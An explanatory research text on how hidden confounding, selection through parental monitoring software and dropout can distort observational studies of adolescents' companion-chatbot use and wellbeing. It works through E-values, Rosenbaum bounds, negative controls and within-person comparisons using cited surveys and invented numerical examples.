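Researchers could match users and non-users perfectly on loneliness and still miss other differences that strongly affect adolescents' mental health over the next year. A boy with plenty of friends may tell a Character.AI character about his parents' fights because he would be ashamed to tell them. If he is depressed a year later, the fights may be the reason, rather than the chatbot.

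A prior difference between adolescents exaggerates the estimated harm if it makes companion use more likely and later wellbeing worse. It hides harm if it makes use more likely and wellbeing better, or use less likely and wellbeing worse.

| Hidden difference | Likely bias | Questionnaire | School record | Health record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier depression or anxiety | Exaggerates harm | Yes | Rarely | Only if a clinician saw it |
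| Treatment for either | Could go both ways | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Bullying and friendship trouble | Exaggerates harm | Yes | Only incidents that reach a teacher | Rarely |
| Family conflict | Exaggerates harm | Yes, ideally from parent and child | Only serious cases | Rarely |
| Low self-esteem | Exaggerates harm | Yes | No | No |
| Close parental supervision | Could go both ways | Yes, ideally from parent and child | No | No |
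| Sudden life events | Usually exaggerates harm | Only with frequent questions | Some, such as a change of school | Some, such as an injury |
| Other heavy screen use | Usually exaggerates harm | Poorly; a device log is better | No | No |

### Earlier distress and its treatment

Talking to a chatbot takes little energy, even for someone who has none for friends, so depression can lead to companion use, and depression often lasts or comes back. Matching on a depression score from before use began removes much of this confounding, but the score covers only the previous two weeks. Two girls may both score 5 in September, one because she has never been depressed and the other because she started antidepressants in the spring. The second girl is more likely to be depressed by the following summer, whether or not she talks to a chatbot.

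RAND's survey of 12- to 21-year-olds suggests that users and non-users have different medical histories. Among those who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which implies about 17% among the rest. After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and where respondents lived, McBain and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.89 (95% CI 1.18 to 3.03), so demographic matching would not remove this difference. It isn't clear whether the chatbot use or the conversation with a physician came first, because the chatbot question covered respondents' whole lives. Some may have gone to a doctor because a chatbot suggested it.

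If chatbot users are more likely than non-users to see a doctor about their mental health, it is hard to predict which way this would bias a study. Adolescents who see a doctor for this reason are usually in distress, which would make chatbots look harmful. But they may also get treatment that works, which could make users improve more than non-users even if chatbots had no effect.

Health records show who received treatment, but McBain and colleagues cite evidence that four in ten American teenagers with a recent major depressive episode received no mental health services. In an invented example, the chatbot has no effect, but 30% of users and 10% of non-users are depressed at baseline. A year later, half of the depressed adolescents and a tenth of the others have low wellbeing, so low wellbeing is 8 percentage points more common among users. If health records identify 60% of the depressed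 adolescents in each group, matching on the records still leaves a gap of 3.4 points.

### Family, friends and self-esteem

An adolescent whose parents fight or whose classmates exclude her has a reason to look for a sympathetic listener, and she is also at higher risk of depression. An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how large such differences are. In it, 284 adolescents chose between a friend-like chatbot and one that emphasized that it had no feelings. One parent of each adolescent rated the child's relationships with family and peers, while the adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety, on scales with a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population.

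Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot averaged 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9 among those who preferred the less friendly one. For anxiety, the averages were 51.3 and 44.9. Both gaps exceed half a standard deviation, but the estimates are rough because only about 35 adolescents preferred the less friendly chatbot. Parents' ratings of depression did not differ significantly between the two groups.

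Parents rated the relationships and adolescents chose the chatbot, so gloomy adolescents could not have produced the link by answering every question negatively. The differences in family relationships, peer relationships and anxiety remained after Kim and colleagues adjusted for mental health diagnoses, so a matched study that relied on diagnoses in health records would have missed them. Matching on loneliness might not have been enough either. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no two groups differed significantly on a social isolation scale much like the UCLA Loneliness Scale.

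Low self-esteem could work in a similar way, if teenagers who expect other people to judge them find a chatbot safer. *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026) reports a survey of 42,772 Czech pupils aged 13 to 17. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the pupils into three groups by how they valued themselves at home, at school and among peers. In the low self-esteem group, 43% had talked to AI as a friend at least sometimes, compared with 25% in the high group (an odds ratio of 2.24). One in five of the low group found AI easier to confide in than a person, compared with 7% of the high group. The low group was also more distressed, with a median score of 6 out of 12 for symptoms of depression and anxiety, compared with 3 in the high group.

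The high and low self-esteem groups differed most in how they valued themselves at home, so low self-esteem in this survey may partly reflect family trouble. Because the survey is cross-sectional, it also can't rule out that talking to AI as a friend lowers self-esteem. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* raises the same problem for research on insecure attachment, which may come before chatbot use, develop alongside it, or reflect something unmeasured in the person's background. A study of new users could show which came first. It should match on full self-esteem scores, because the Czech model separated the three groups poorly and many pupils must have been near a boundary.

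### When several differences add up

The confounders in the table often occur together, so it matters whether each one adds information beyond the others. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, tested this with the OxWell survey of English schools from February to May 2025. Of the 24,132 pupils, mostly from Oxfordshire and Liverpool, 662 had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The odds ratios below come from a single model, so each is adjusted for the others and for age group, ethnicity and several other characteristics.

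| Characteristic | Odds ratio for using a chatbot for support | 95% CI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depression and anxiety, per standard deviation | 1.46 | 1.32 to 1.62 |
| Has ever self-harmed | 1.39 | 1.09 to 1.78 |
| Often lonely | 1.58 | 1.20 to 2.10 |
| Bullying a few times in recent months | 1.42 | 1.14 to 1.76 |
| Bullying two or three times a month | 1.57 | 1.05 to 2.28 |
| Often short of food | 1.87 | 1.18 to 2.85 |
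| Trans or gender diverse | 2.24 | 1.61 to 3.09 |

None of these ratios is very large, but they multiply. Take a pupil who is often lonely, has self-harmed, has been bullied a few times and scores one standard deviation higher for depression and anxiety. Her odds of using a chatbot for support are about 4.6 times those of an otherwise similar pupil with none of these problems. If researchers matched her with a non-user who was equally lonely but had none of the other problems, her odds would still be 2.9 times as high.

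Health records would again miss many of these pupils. Only 46.1% of those who used a chatbot for support had also used formal services, such as health or social care, in the past year.

The survey probably overstates how much companion users in general differ from non-users. Pupils who seek mental health support are likely to have a problem they want help with, whereas pupils who role-play may not. The survey also measured everything at a single point in time. Still, it is the best evidence here that matching on loneliness alone would leave other differences in place.

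### Sudden events, supervision and screen time

An assault or a bereavement can lead an adolescent to use a chatbot within days and affect her wellbeing for years. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* describes a survey of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, a quarter of whom had used AI chatbots for mental health support. The share was 38% among victims of serious violence and 44% among perpetrators, according to The Independent's *Staggering number of teens using chatbots for mental health support*. These figures don't show whether the violence came first, but violence could plausibly lead to both chatbot use and low wellbeing.

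(The OxWell figure is only 2.7%. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that their estimate may be conservative because their survey asked about sources of support and listed chatbots among many others, while other surveys start from what people do with AI.)

Researchers who ask about major events every month can at least see whether one happened just before an adolescent first used a chatbot. They need to ask non-users on the same schedule, or they will find more events among users because they asked users more often.

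Parental supervision can bias a study in either direction. A mother who checks her son's phone may stop him from installing a companion app, and she may also notice early that he is unhappy and get him help. Less supervised adolescents would then use companions more and do worse, which would make companions look more harmful than they are. But a father may take away his daughter's phone because she has started to self-harm. She would then be counted as a non-user with low wellbeing, which would make companions look less harmful than they are.

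Matching on family income would capture some of the difference in supervision. *Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use* found that higher-income families restricted phone use more, and that restriction was associated with less smartphone addiction among adolescents. But the indirect link from income through restriction to addiction was small, so income is a weak substitute for asking about rules. *Will restricting the age of access to social media reduce mental illness* suggests that researchers also consider whether rules are consistent, for example when a child lives in two households. A girl who isn't allowed to use Replika at her mother's house might use it every weekend at her father's.

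Adolescents who use their phones late into the night are more likely to come across a companion app, and they also lose sleep. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites research linking dependence on chatbots with dependence on smartphones and the internet, and with depression and anxiety. Poor self-control could contribute to several of these. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who had more trouble with inhibition, emotional control and planning were more likely to use generative AI.

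A device log from the weeks before first use is the best way to measure other screen time. Screen time after first use may be a mediator, so researchers should not match on it.

### Families who install monitoring software

Even if researchers measured every confounder in the table, the way people enter the sample could still produce a false result. Device logs come only from families who put software on a child's phone. Aura's software cost $99 to $199 a year, and in the study of messages by Maheux and colleagues, 98.6% of users had Apple devices. Parents who monitor their children may also parent differently. In *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026) surveyed 525 Dutch parents and their adolescent children and found that digital tracking was linked to overprotection.

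If monitored families differ from others only in being richer or more protective, a comparison among them can still be correct for them, though it may not apply to other families. The comparison is biased when a family's decision to install the monitoring software depends on both the adolescent's chatbot use and wellbeing.

In an invented population of 1,000 adolescents, 200 use companions, and a quarter of both users and non-users are unhappy, so companion use and unhappiness are unrelated. Their parents decide whether to install monitoring software. In the first version, many parents act on either worry alone. 10% install the software if their child neither uses a companion nor seems unhappy, 40% if only one of these is true, and 50% if both are. In the second version, most parents are alarmed only by the combination, and the figures are 10%, 20% and 80%.

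| | All 1,000 adolescents | Monitored, either worry is enough | Monitored, the combination alarms parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companion users who are unhappy | 50 of 200 (25%) | 25 of 85 (29%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Non-users who are unhappy | 200 of 800 (25%) | 80 of 140 (57%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The same population makes companions look protective in one sample and harmful in the other. A simple formula gives the size of the distortion. Selection multiplies the odds ratio between companion use and unhappiness by

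(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

where p is the share of each group that ends up in the sample. The first subscript is 1 for companion users and 0 for non-users, and the second is 1 for unhappy adolescents and 0 for contented ones. In the first version, the factor is (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.31, and in the second it is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 2. If parents responded only to unhappiness, or only to chatbot use, the factor would be 1 and the odds ratio would be correct.

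Researchers can avoid most of this problem by recruiting families before the adolescent has used a companion chatbot. Parents can't respond to chatbot use that hasn't happened, although they may respond to something that later leads to it, such as their child starting to hide in her room.

Monitoring can also change the outcome. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* studied parents who had received an alert from monitoring software, and about a quarter reported that it had damaged their child's trust in them. If an adolescent tells a chatbot about his feelings and the software alerts his parents, he may feel worse because of the alert. Comparing him with a non-user who tells no one, and so triggers no alert, would then count harm from the monitoring as an effect of the chatbot.

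School surveys avoid the monitoring problem, but they miss absent pupils, some of whom will be absent because they are unhappy. Consent rules also affect who takes part. *The prevalence of eating difficulties in children and young people in England*, which used an earlier OxWell survey, explains that vulnerable pupils are more likely to take part when parents have to opt out than when they have to opt in. The Czech researchers acknowledge that their survey, which required parents' consent, may under-represent the most disengaged or high-risk families.

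Many eligible pupils don't complete surveys. In the 2025 OxWell survey, a quarter of those who consented never reached the question about AI. *Adolescents' Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support* (Myers, Kouros and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,458 adolescents across eight American school campuses completed its survey, 53% of those eligible. These participation rates alone are not enough to calculate the selection factor, because it also depends on how many of the missing pupils use companion chatbots, are unhappy, or both.

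### Adolescents who drop out

Dropout is selection after a study starts, and it can hide harm if the worst-affected users are more likely to leave. In a hypothetical study, 100 heavy users and 100 non-users are alike at baseline, and heavy use raises the share with low wellbeing from 20% to 35%. At the end of the year, only 40% of the heavy users with low wellbeing answer the final questionnaire, perhaps because they are too miserable to respond, compared with 80% of everyone else.

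| | Low wellbeing, everyone | Answered the final questionnaire | Low wellbeing, those who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 35 of 100 (35%) | 66 | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Non-users | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 | 16 of 80 (20%) |

The formula for selection gives a factor of (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.5, which cuts the odds ratio from 2.15 to 1.08, so nearly all of the harm disappears. A perfect match at baseline does not prevent this, because the groups became different afterwards.

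A low response rate among unhappy adolescents would not by itself have hidden the effect. If the response rate among non-users with low wellbeing were also only 40%, the factor would be 1. The study would find low wellbeing in 21% of heavy users and 11% of non-users, so the odds ratio would still be 2.15, though the gap in risk would fall from 15 percentage points to 10. The bias depends mostly on whether unhappy users leave at a different rate from unhappy non-users. They might, for instance, if adolescents who have grown attached to a chatbot don't want researchers to know how much they use it.

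Little is known about who drops out of studies of companion chatbots. The best evidence comes from the year-long study of adult Character.AI users, most of whom did not return. Zhang and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the intensity of chatbot use multiplied the odds of returning by 0.63. People with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return, by a factor of 0.73, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unhappiness drove people away. The largest part of the loss came from the 59.5% of original participants who were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them.

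These results are only mildly reassuring. They concern wellbeing at the start, but the greater worry is adolescents who get worse later. The published model also has no term for the combination of heavy use and low wellbeing, so it can't show whether unhappy heavy users were especially likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues used Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the analyses. They acknowledge that this can't eliminate bias from causes of dropout they did not observe.

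Researchers can learn more by following up some of the people who left. In the example, 34 heavy users are missing. If researchers picked half of them at random, phoned until they answered and asked only the wellbeing questions, they would find low wellbeing in about 62% of those they reached. Applying that share to all 34 adds 21 cases to the 14 already known, which gives the true figure of 35 in 100.

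## How strong hidden confounding would have to be

Researchers can't measure everything that separates companion users from non-users, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to overturn their result. This calculation, called sensitivity analysis, gives readers a number to compare with what they know about adolescents, though it doesn't remove any bias.

### The bounding factor

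A hidden confounder distorts a comparison through its links with wellbeing and with chatbot use. Let a be the most it can multiply the risk of low wellbeing among adolescents with the same measured characteristics and the same chatbot use. Let b be how many times more common it is among users than among otherwise similar non-users. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived the most that such a confounder can inflate a risk ratio:

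bounding factor = a × b / (a + b − 1)

In the invented example of a false gradient, chatbots harm nobody, but heavy users have 1.69 times the risk of low wellbeing that non-users have, because more of them were lonely beforehand. Loneliness quadruples that risk, so a = 4. It affects 63% of heavy users and 24% of non-users, so b = 2.64. The bounding factor is 4 × 2.64 / (4 + 2.64 − 1) = 1.87. This is larger than 1.69, so confounding of this strength is enough to explain the whole ratio.

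The factor is larger than 1.69 because it describes the worst case, in which every heavy user is lonely. In that case, 40% of heavy users would have low wellbeing. With b still at 2.64, 38% of non-users would be lonely, and 0.38 × 40% + 0.62 × 10% = 21.4% of all non-users would have low wellbeing. Dividing 40 by 21.4 gives the factor of 1.87.

The bounding factor cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. If family conflict is only 1.2 times as common among users as among non-users, it cannot inflate the ratio by more than a factor of 1.2, however badly it affects the adolescents who live with it.

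Ding and VanderWeele point out that older methods often assumed a single confounder, a confounder with only two values, or one whose effect was the same with and without the exposure. Their formula needs none of these assumptions. It also covers several confounders at once, but a and b then describe their combination. For example, a might compare adolescents who are lonely, bullied and short of sleep with adolescents who have none of these problems, and could be much larger than the ratio for any one problem.

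### The E-value

Researchers seldom know a or b for something they didn't measure. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, therefore proposed reporting the value that would be just large enough to explain away the result if a and b were equal. They call it the E-value. Setting a × b / (a + b − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, with a = b, gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

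For a ratio below 1, researchers first take its inverse.

| Result | Risk ratio | E-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented false gradient, heavy users against non-users | 1.69 | 2.76 |
| Ontario survey, before adjustment | 1.98 | 3.37 |
| Ontario survey, after adjustment | 1.26 | 1.83 |
| Survey of American adults, daily AI users against everyone else | about 1.14 | 1.53 |

(The 2.76 comes from the unrounded ratio.) The invented result has a fairly high E-value even though it is completely false. Loneliness is only 2.64 times as common among the heavy users, which is below the E-value. But its fourfold link with low wellbeing is more than strong enough to compensate.

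VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. In the invented example, the lower limit is about 1.18, which has an E-value of about 1.6. A confounder with both links at 1.6 could make the result statistically non-significant, even if it could not explain the whole estimate. If the interval already includes 1, this second E-value is 1.

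The Ontario study, which compared pupils who had sought emotional support from chatbots with pupils who had not, has an E-value of 1.83 after adjustment. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a very similar E-value from research on breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, where the risk ratio was 0.80 and the E-values were 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the confidence limit. They did not consider it implausible that a confounder could be associated with both breastfeeding and leukaemia by risk ratios of 1.4. They judged the evidence for causation weaker than in a study of deaths from respiratory infection, where formula-fed infants had 3.9 times the risk of breastfed infants and the E-value was 7.26.

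Emotional problems from the year before are an obvious candidate for a hidden confounder in Ontario. If they triple a pupil's risk of emotional problems now, the bounding factor implies that they could explain the ratio of 1.26 if they were 1.45 times as common among pupils who sought support from chatbots. That figure assumes the worst case, however. If 30% of the other pupils had earlier problems, 51% of the chatbot users would need to have had them. This is a wide gap between groups that the researchers had already made comparable on loneliness and the sense of mattering to others. Earlier problems could plausibly explain much of the remaining association, but they might explain all of it only in combination with bullying or family conflict.

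The E-value formula is for risk ratios, but many studies report other measures. When more than 15% of people have the outcome, VanderWeele and Ding advise replacing an odds ratio with its square root. In their survey of American adults, Perlis and colleagues found that daily AI users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The square root is 1.14, which gives an E-value of 1.53, or 1.35 for the lower confidence limit. Treating 1.29 as a risk ratio would give an E-value of 1.90 and overstate how strong confounding would have to be to explain the association.

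A difference in average scores can be converted to an approximate risk ratio with RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference in standard deviations. If a matched study with 390 adolescents in each group finds a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the E-value will be about 1.7 for the estimate and 1.3 for the confidence limit. Researchers can calculate this before they recruit anyone. VanderWeele and Ding suggest that a small E-value at the design stage may be a reason to wait for a randomised trial. Since a year-long trial of companion chatbots in adolescents is unlikely, it is probably better to spend more of the budget on measuring earlier distress and loneliness.

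### Rosenbaum's bounds for matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a sensitivity analysis for matched pairs. In a study that pairs each heavy user with a similar non-user and records who has low wellbeing a year later, the analysis uses only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one of the two has low wellbeing. Pairs in which both or neither do give no information about which of the two is worse off.

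Suppose the user is the worse-off member in 65 of 100 discordant pairs. If chatbots have no effect and the pairs have no hidden differences, each pair is like a coin toss, and the chance of 65 or more is about 0.2%. Now suppose hidden differences can make one member's odds of being the user up to Γ (gamma) times the other's. In the worst case, the member more likely to be the user is always the one who will have low wellbeing. The user is then worse off with probability Γ / (1 + Γ), even though chatbots have no effect.

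| Γ | Highest probability that the user is the worse-off one | Highest one-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no hidden differences) | 50% | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.68 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.3, which is a low value. In the OxWell survey of English pupils, being bullied a few times, having self-harmed and often being lonely each raised the odds of using a chatbot for mental health support by a factor of more than 1.3, even after adjustment for one another.

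But Γ describes only the link with use, and the worst case assumes that the hidden difference predicts low wellbeing almost perfectly. Real confounders don't. Statisticians can split Γ into a link with use, Λ, and a link with being the worse-off member of the pair, Δ, both as odds ratios:

Γ = (Λ × Δ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

The odds ratio for pupils who were often lonely in the OxWell survey was 1.58. At that odds ratio, loneliness would produce a Γ of 1.3 only if it also multiplied the odds of being the worse-off member of a matched pair by about 3.8. In the Norwegian HUNT study, adolescents who felt lonely very often had 3.6 times the odds of depression as young adults, after adjustment for age and gender only. These figures come from different populations, and the HUNT figure covers a longer period, but they suggest that loneliness could come close to overturning the result of a study that matched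 only on demographics.

It takes less hidden confounding to make a result lose significance than to explain the whole estimate. In the example, users are worse off in 65 pairs and better off in 35, a ratio of 1.86, so Γ would have to be 1.86 before hidden differences alone would be expected to produce that split. A larger study with the same split would stay significant under stronger confounding. With 650 of 1,000 discordant pairs, Γ would have to reach about 1.66 before the result lost significance. Adding more pairs could not raise that threshold above 1.86, because a larger sample reduces only random error. VanderWeele and Ding note that the E-value for a confidence limit has a similar ceiling.

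### The argument over E-values

E-values take seconds to calculate, which critics see as part of the problem. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that together presented 516 E-values by the end of 2018. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings.

An E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone. Two studies with a risk ratio of 1.26 have the same E-value, even if one matched adolescents only on age and the other on age, prior depression, loneliness and forty other characteristics. Researchers' labels for E-values can be arbitrary. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia*, a cohort study of pregnant women, describes its result as "moderately robust" with an E-value of 1.73, which is lower than the Ontario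 survey's.

Critics disagree about whether E-values understate or overstate the threat from hidden confounding. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) describes both criticisms. John Ioannidis and colleagues argued that a high E-value may give false comfort, because dozens of weak confounders could together exceed it. Greenland had argued that a low E-value can cause needless alarm, because matching on strong measured confounders also removes some of the bias from related unmeasured confounders.

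To show that both can be right, Sjölander and Greenland used data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They compared later diagnoses of depression, anxiety or stress between patients who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers before their cancer diagnosis and those who had not. They assumed that the 14 measured confounders were the complete set, which made the true risk ratio 1.15, and then pretended that some or all of the 14 were unmeasured. With none controlled, the risk ratio was 1.24 and the E-value was 1.79.

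The hidden confounders in this simulation had links of at least 9.93 with painkiller use and 261 with the outcome. Their bounding factor was about 9.6, so the true ratio could have been as low as 0.13, but the actual bias was only 7%. The links are so large because they are defined by the most extreme comparison among all possible combinations of 14 characteristics, and very few patients have the most extreme ones. A researcher who guessed the links correctly would therefore have been far too pessimistic about the result. With several hidden confounders, comparing an E-value with the links can be almost useless.

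VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers misuse the E-value but reply that the usual alternative, not discussing unmeasured confounding at all, is worse. Of the 69 papers without E-values that Blum's team examined from the same journals, 52 apparently didn't discuss it. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend naming the likely hidden confounders, reporting E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit, and comparing these with how strongly confounders measured in the same study or earlier ones are associated with the exposure and outcome.

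In the invented example of matching on family status, 26.7% of heavy users and 21.7% of non-users had low wellbeing after matching, a ratio of 1.23 with an E-value of 1.76. Before matching, coming from a poorer family was 1.78 times as common among heavy users as among non-users, and it multiplied the risk of low wellbeing by up to 1.67. The bounding factor for those links is 1.21, so another confounder as strong as family status, and unrelated to it, could explain nearly all of the remaining ratio. It is much easier for readers to judge whether such a confounder is likely than whether an E-value of 1.76 is large.

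In that example, the remaining ratio was entirely causal, because heavy use added 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. A low E-value means the evidence for harm is weak, but it is not evidence that there is no harm.

VanderWeele and Mathur think a study's data probably can't answer its question if researchers know of three or four important confounders they didn't measure. A companion chatbot study that matches only on age, sex and family background leaves out at least that many, including earlier depression, loneliness, bullying and family conflict. An E-value is more useful once researchers have measured these and want to know how strong any remaining confounding would have to be to explain the result.

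### Homework as a negative control

Researchers can also look for signs of hidden confounding by repeating the analysis with a negative control, a comparison in which the chatbot can have no effect, and checking whether a difference still appears. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for using a negative control to detect bias. It must have no causal link with the variable it is tested against, and it must share the biases of the main comparison.

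One way to test for hidden confounding is to replace companion use with homework-only chatbot use as the exposure. Researchers could match adolescents who use chatbots only for homework with adolescents who never use them, and compare their wellbeing a year later. (The grading scheme for companion use puts both groups in the "none" grade, so researchers would have to split that grade.) If homework use cannot affect wellbeing and the homework users still do worse, something other than the chatbot is responsible.

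The Ontario survey allows a rough version of this test. According to Medical Dialogues, pupils who used AI more for schoolwork had more emotional problems, even in the fully adjusted analysis. The White Hatter's *When Kids Turn to AI for Emotional Support* describes this association as modest, and weaker than the one for emotional support. If schoolwork use is harmless, adjusting for demographics, loneliness and mattering must have left some bias, and part of the 1.26 for emotional support may be bias too.

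But schoolwork use may not be harmless. A boy who lets ChatGPT write his essays could fall behind and start to dread exams. The two kinds of use also overlap. The University of Ottawa reports that pupils who used AI a lot for schoolwork were more likely to use it for emotional reasons, and some who confided in a chatbot may have reported only their schoolwork use. Either problem could produce a link between schoolwork use and distress without any hidden confounding.

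A reassuring result can be just as misleading. Among American adults, Perlis and colleagues found that personal use of AI was associated with depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This makes it less likely that something common to all AI users, such as long hours at a screen, explains the link with personal use. It does little to rule out loneliness as the explanation, because lonely people have no particular reason to use AI more for work or school.

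In the false-gradient example, homework-only use can reveal confounding by loneliness only if it is also associated with loneliness. If 24% of homework-only users are lonely, the same share as among non-users, 17.2% of both groups will have low wellbeing. The negative control will then show no association, even though the ratio of 1.69 for heavy companion use is entirely due to confounding. If 40% of homework-only users are lonely, 22% will have low wellbeing, and the resulting ratio of 1.28 will correctly indicate bias.

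Dividing 1.69 by 1.28 does not recover the effect of companion use, because the result is 1.32 and the true ratio is 1. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that bias in the two comparisons need not have the same size or even the same direction. Some methods use negative controls to correct an estimate, but they require further assumptions, and the corrected estimate can be badly wrong when those assumptions don't hold.

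A study can compare companion users with people who use chatbots for other purposes, instead of comparing homework users with non-users. Bots and colleagues treat such active comparators as a special type of negative control exposure. The study of Replika users on Reddit similarly used people from ChatGPT forums as a comparison group, and the increase in posts about loneliness remained. General enthusiasm for chatbots is therefore a poor explanation for the increase, but whatever draws people to Replika in particular could still explain it.

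### Wellbeing before the first day of use

A chatbot cannot affect how a teenager felt before first using one, so earlier wellbeing can serve as a negative control outcome. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* includes outcomes recorded before treatment began among the possible negative control outcomes. If matched users were already worse off than non-users six months before the users started, the matching has failed to account for some difference between the groups.

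The earlier score must be one that researchers did not match on, because matching would make the groups equal on that score even if they still differed in other ways. With monthly questionnaires, researchers could match on September's depression score and use March's score to test the match.

This test can reveal the bias from regression to the mean. In the earlier example, a matched user and non-user both score 10 in September, and the user is expected to score 1.5 points worse than the non-user a year later, even though the chatbot has no effect. The same formula works backwards in time. Non-users average 5, so if scores in March and September correlate at 0.7, the non-user's expected score in March was 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5, while the user's was 10. The expected gap in March, before any chatbot use, is therefore also 1.5 points.

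The test misses anything that changed between the earlier score and the first day of use, such as a parental separation a week before a girl opens Replika.

Checking for low mood before the logged start date can also wrongly suggest confounding if that date is wrong. A boy whose log begins in October may have been using a companion on a school laptop since January. If the chatbot caused his low mood in March, researchers would mistake that harm for confounding. Six months of earlier device data reduce this risk only if they come from a device he used for chatbots.

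Even a suitable negative control can mislead by chance. Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that researchers can never prove that a negative control association is exactly zero, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main comparison. Opposing biases can also cancel out. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a difference in the negative control they would treat as a warning, and check that the study has enough participants to detect it.

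Researchers who use a negative control should also explain why they expect it to share the main comparison's biases, an assumption they cannot test directly. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which only 4.3% explained why the biases were assumed to be shared and 43.5% did not specify the type of bias being addressed.

### Harm hidden by a null result

Hidden confounding can also make a harmful chatbot look harmless. Suppose heavy companion use raises the risk of low wellbeing by a quarter, from 16% to 20%. Among the matched non-users, 90% have a 16% risk. The other 10% are adolescents who began to harm themselves and whose parents then took away their phones. A year later, 56% of this group have low wellbeing. The average among non-users is 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 56% = 20%, so the study finds no difference.

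For an observed ratio of 1, the ordinary E-value is also 1, because there is no association to explain away. This does not prove that chatbots are safe, since confounding could be hiding a harm. VanderWeele and Ding suggest asking how much confounding would be needed to move the estimate to a level that matters. Hiding a true ratio of 1.25 behind an observed ratio of 1 would take confounding that shifts the result by a factor of 1.25, which gives an E-value of 1.81. A hidden difference between users and non-users could do this if it made users look better off and was linked to both chatbot use and the outcome by ratios of 1.81 each.

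The emulated trial of AI use in American adults found that frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the comparison group. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a true increase of one point would be 1.18 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, above that estimate. By the conversion for average scores, a confounder would need links of about 1.8 to hide such an increase. Links of about 1.4 would be enough to make a one-point increase compatible with the data, because the confidence interval already extends to an increase of 0.59 points. One possible confounder is how well people's lives are going, if those who are doing well take on jobs that involve more AI and the survey's baseline questions didn't fully capture this.

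Bots and colleagues warn that negative controls can be poor at detecting biases that push an estimate towards no effect, such as errors in classifying who was exposed. They suggest that a positive control, a comparison in which researchers already know there is an effect, may work better. A study of companion chatbots could check whether its data show that adolescents who are bullied during the year end it with lower wellbeing. If the data don't show this, perhaps because the unhappiest participants have stopped answering the questionnaires, the study's failure to find harm from chatbots should not be taken as reassurance.

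## Comparisons that do not depend on measuring every confounder

Researchers can use E-values and negative controls to assess the risk of hidden confounding, but these methods can't remove it. Comparing a girl with herself in another month, or with her own sister, sometimes can, because whatever is the same on both sides cancels out, including things nobody thought to ask about.

| Comparison | Hidden differences it removes | What can still mislead |
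| --- | --- | --- |
| The same adolescent at different times | Lasting traits, such as shyness | Anything that changes, such as a bad week |
| Siblings | Shared family background | Differences between siblings, such as bullying |
| Users just under and just over an age limit | Nearly everything except which side of the limit they are on | Other changes that come with the same birthday |
| Randomly assigned groups | All of them, on average | Dropout after the trial starts |

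### The same adolescent in different weeks

In a within-person comparison, researchers set an adolescent's weeks with a chatbot against her own weeks without one. Suppose that adolescent i's depression score in week t is

Y_it = α_i + β × X_it + ε_it

where α_i is her usual level, X_it is 1 in a week when she uses a companion and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of the chatbot, and ε_it is everything else that affects her that week. Subtracting her own averages over the whole study (marked with bars) gives

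Y_it − Ȳ_i = β × (X_it − X̄_i) + (ε_it − ε̄_i)

Her usual level has dropped out, along with every lasting cause of it, such as her temperament, her genes or a childhood illness.

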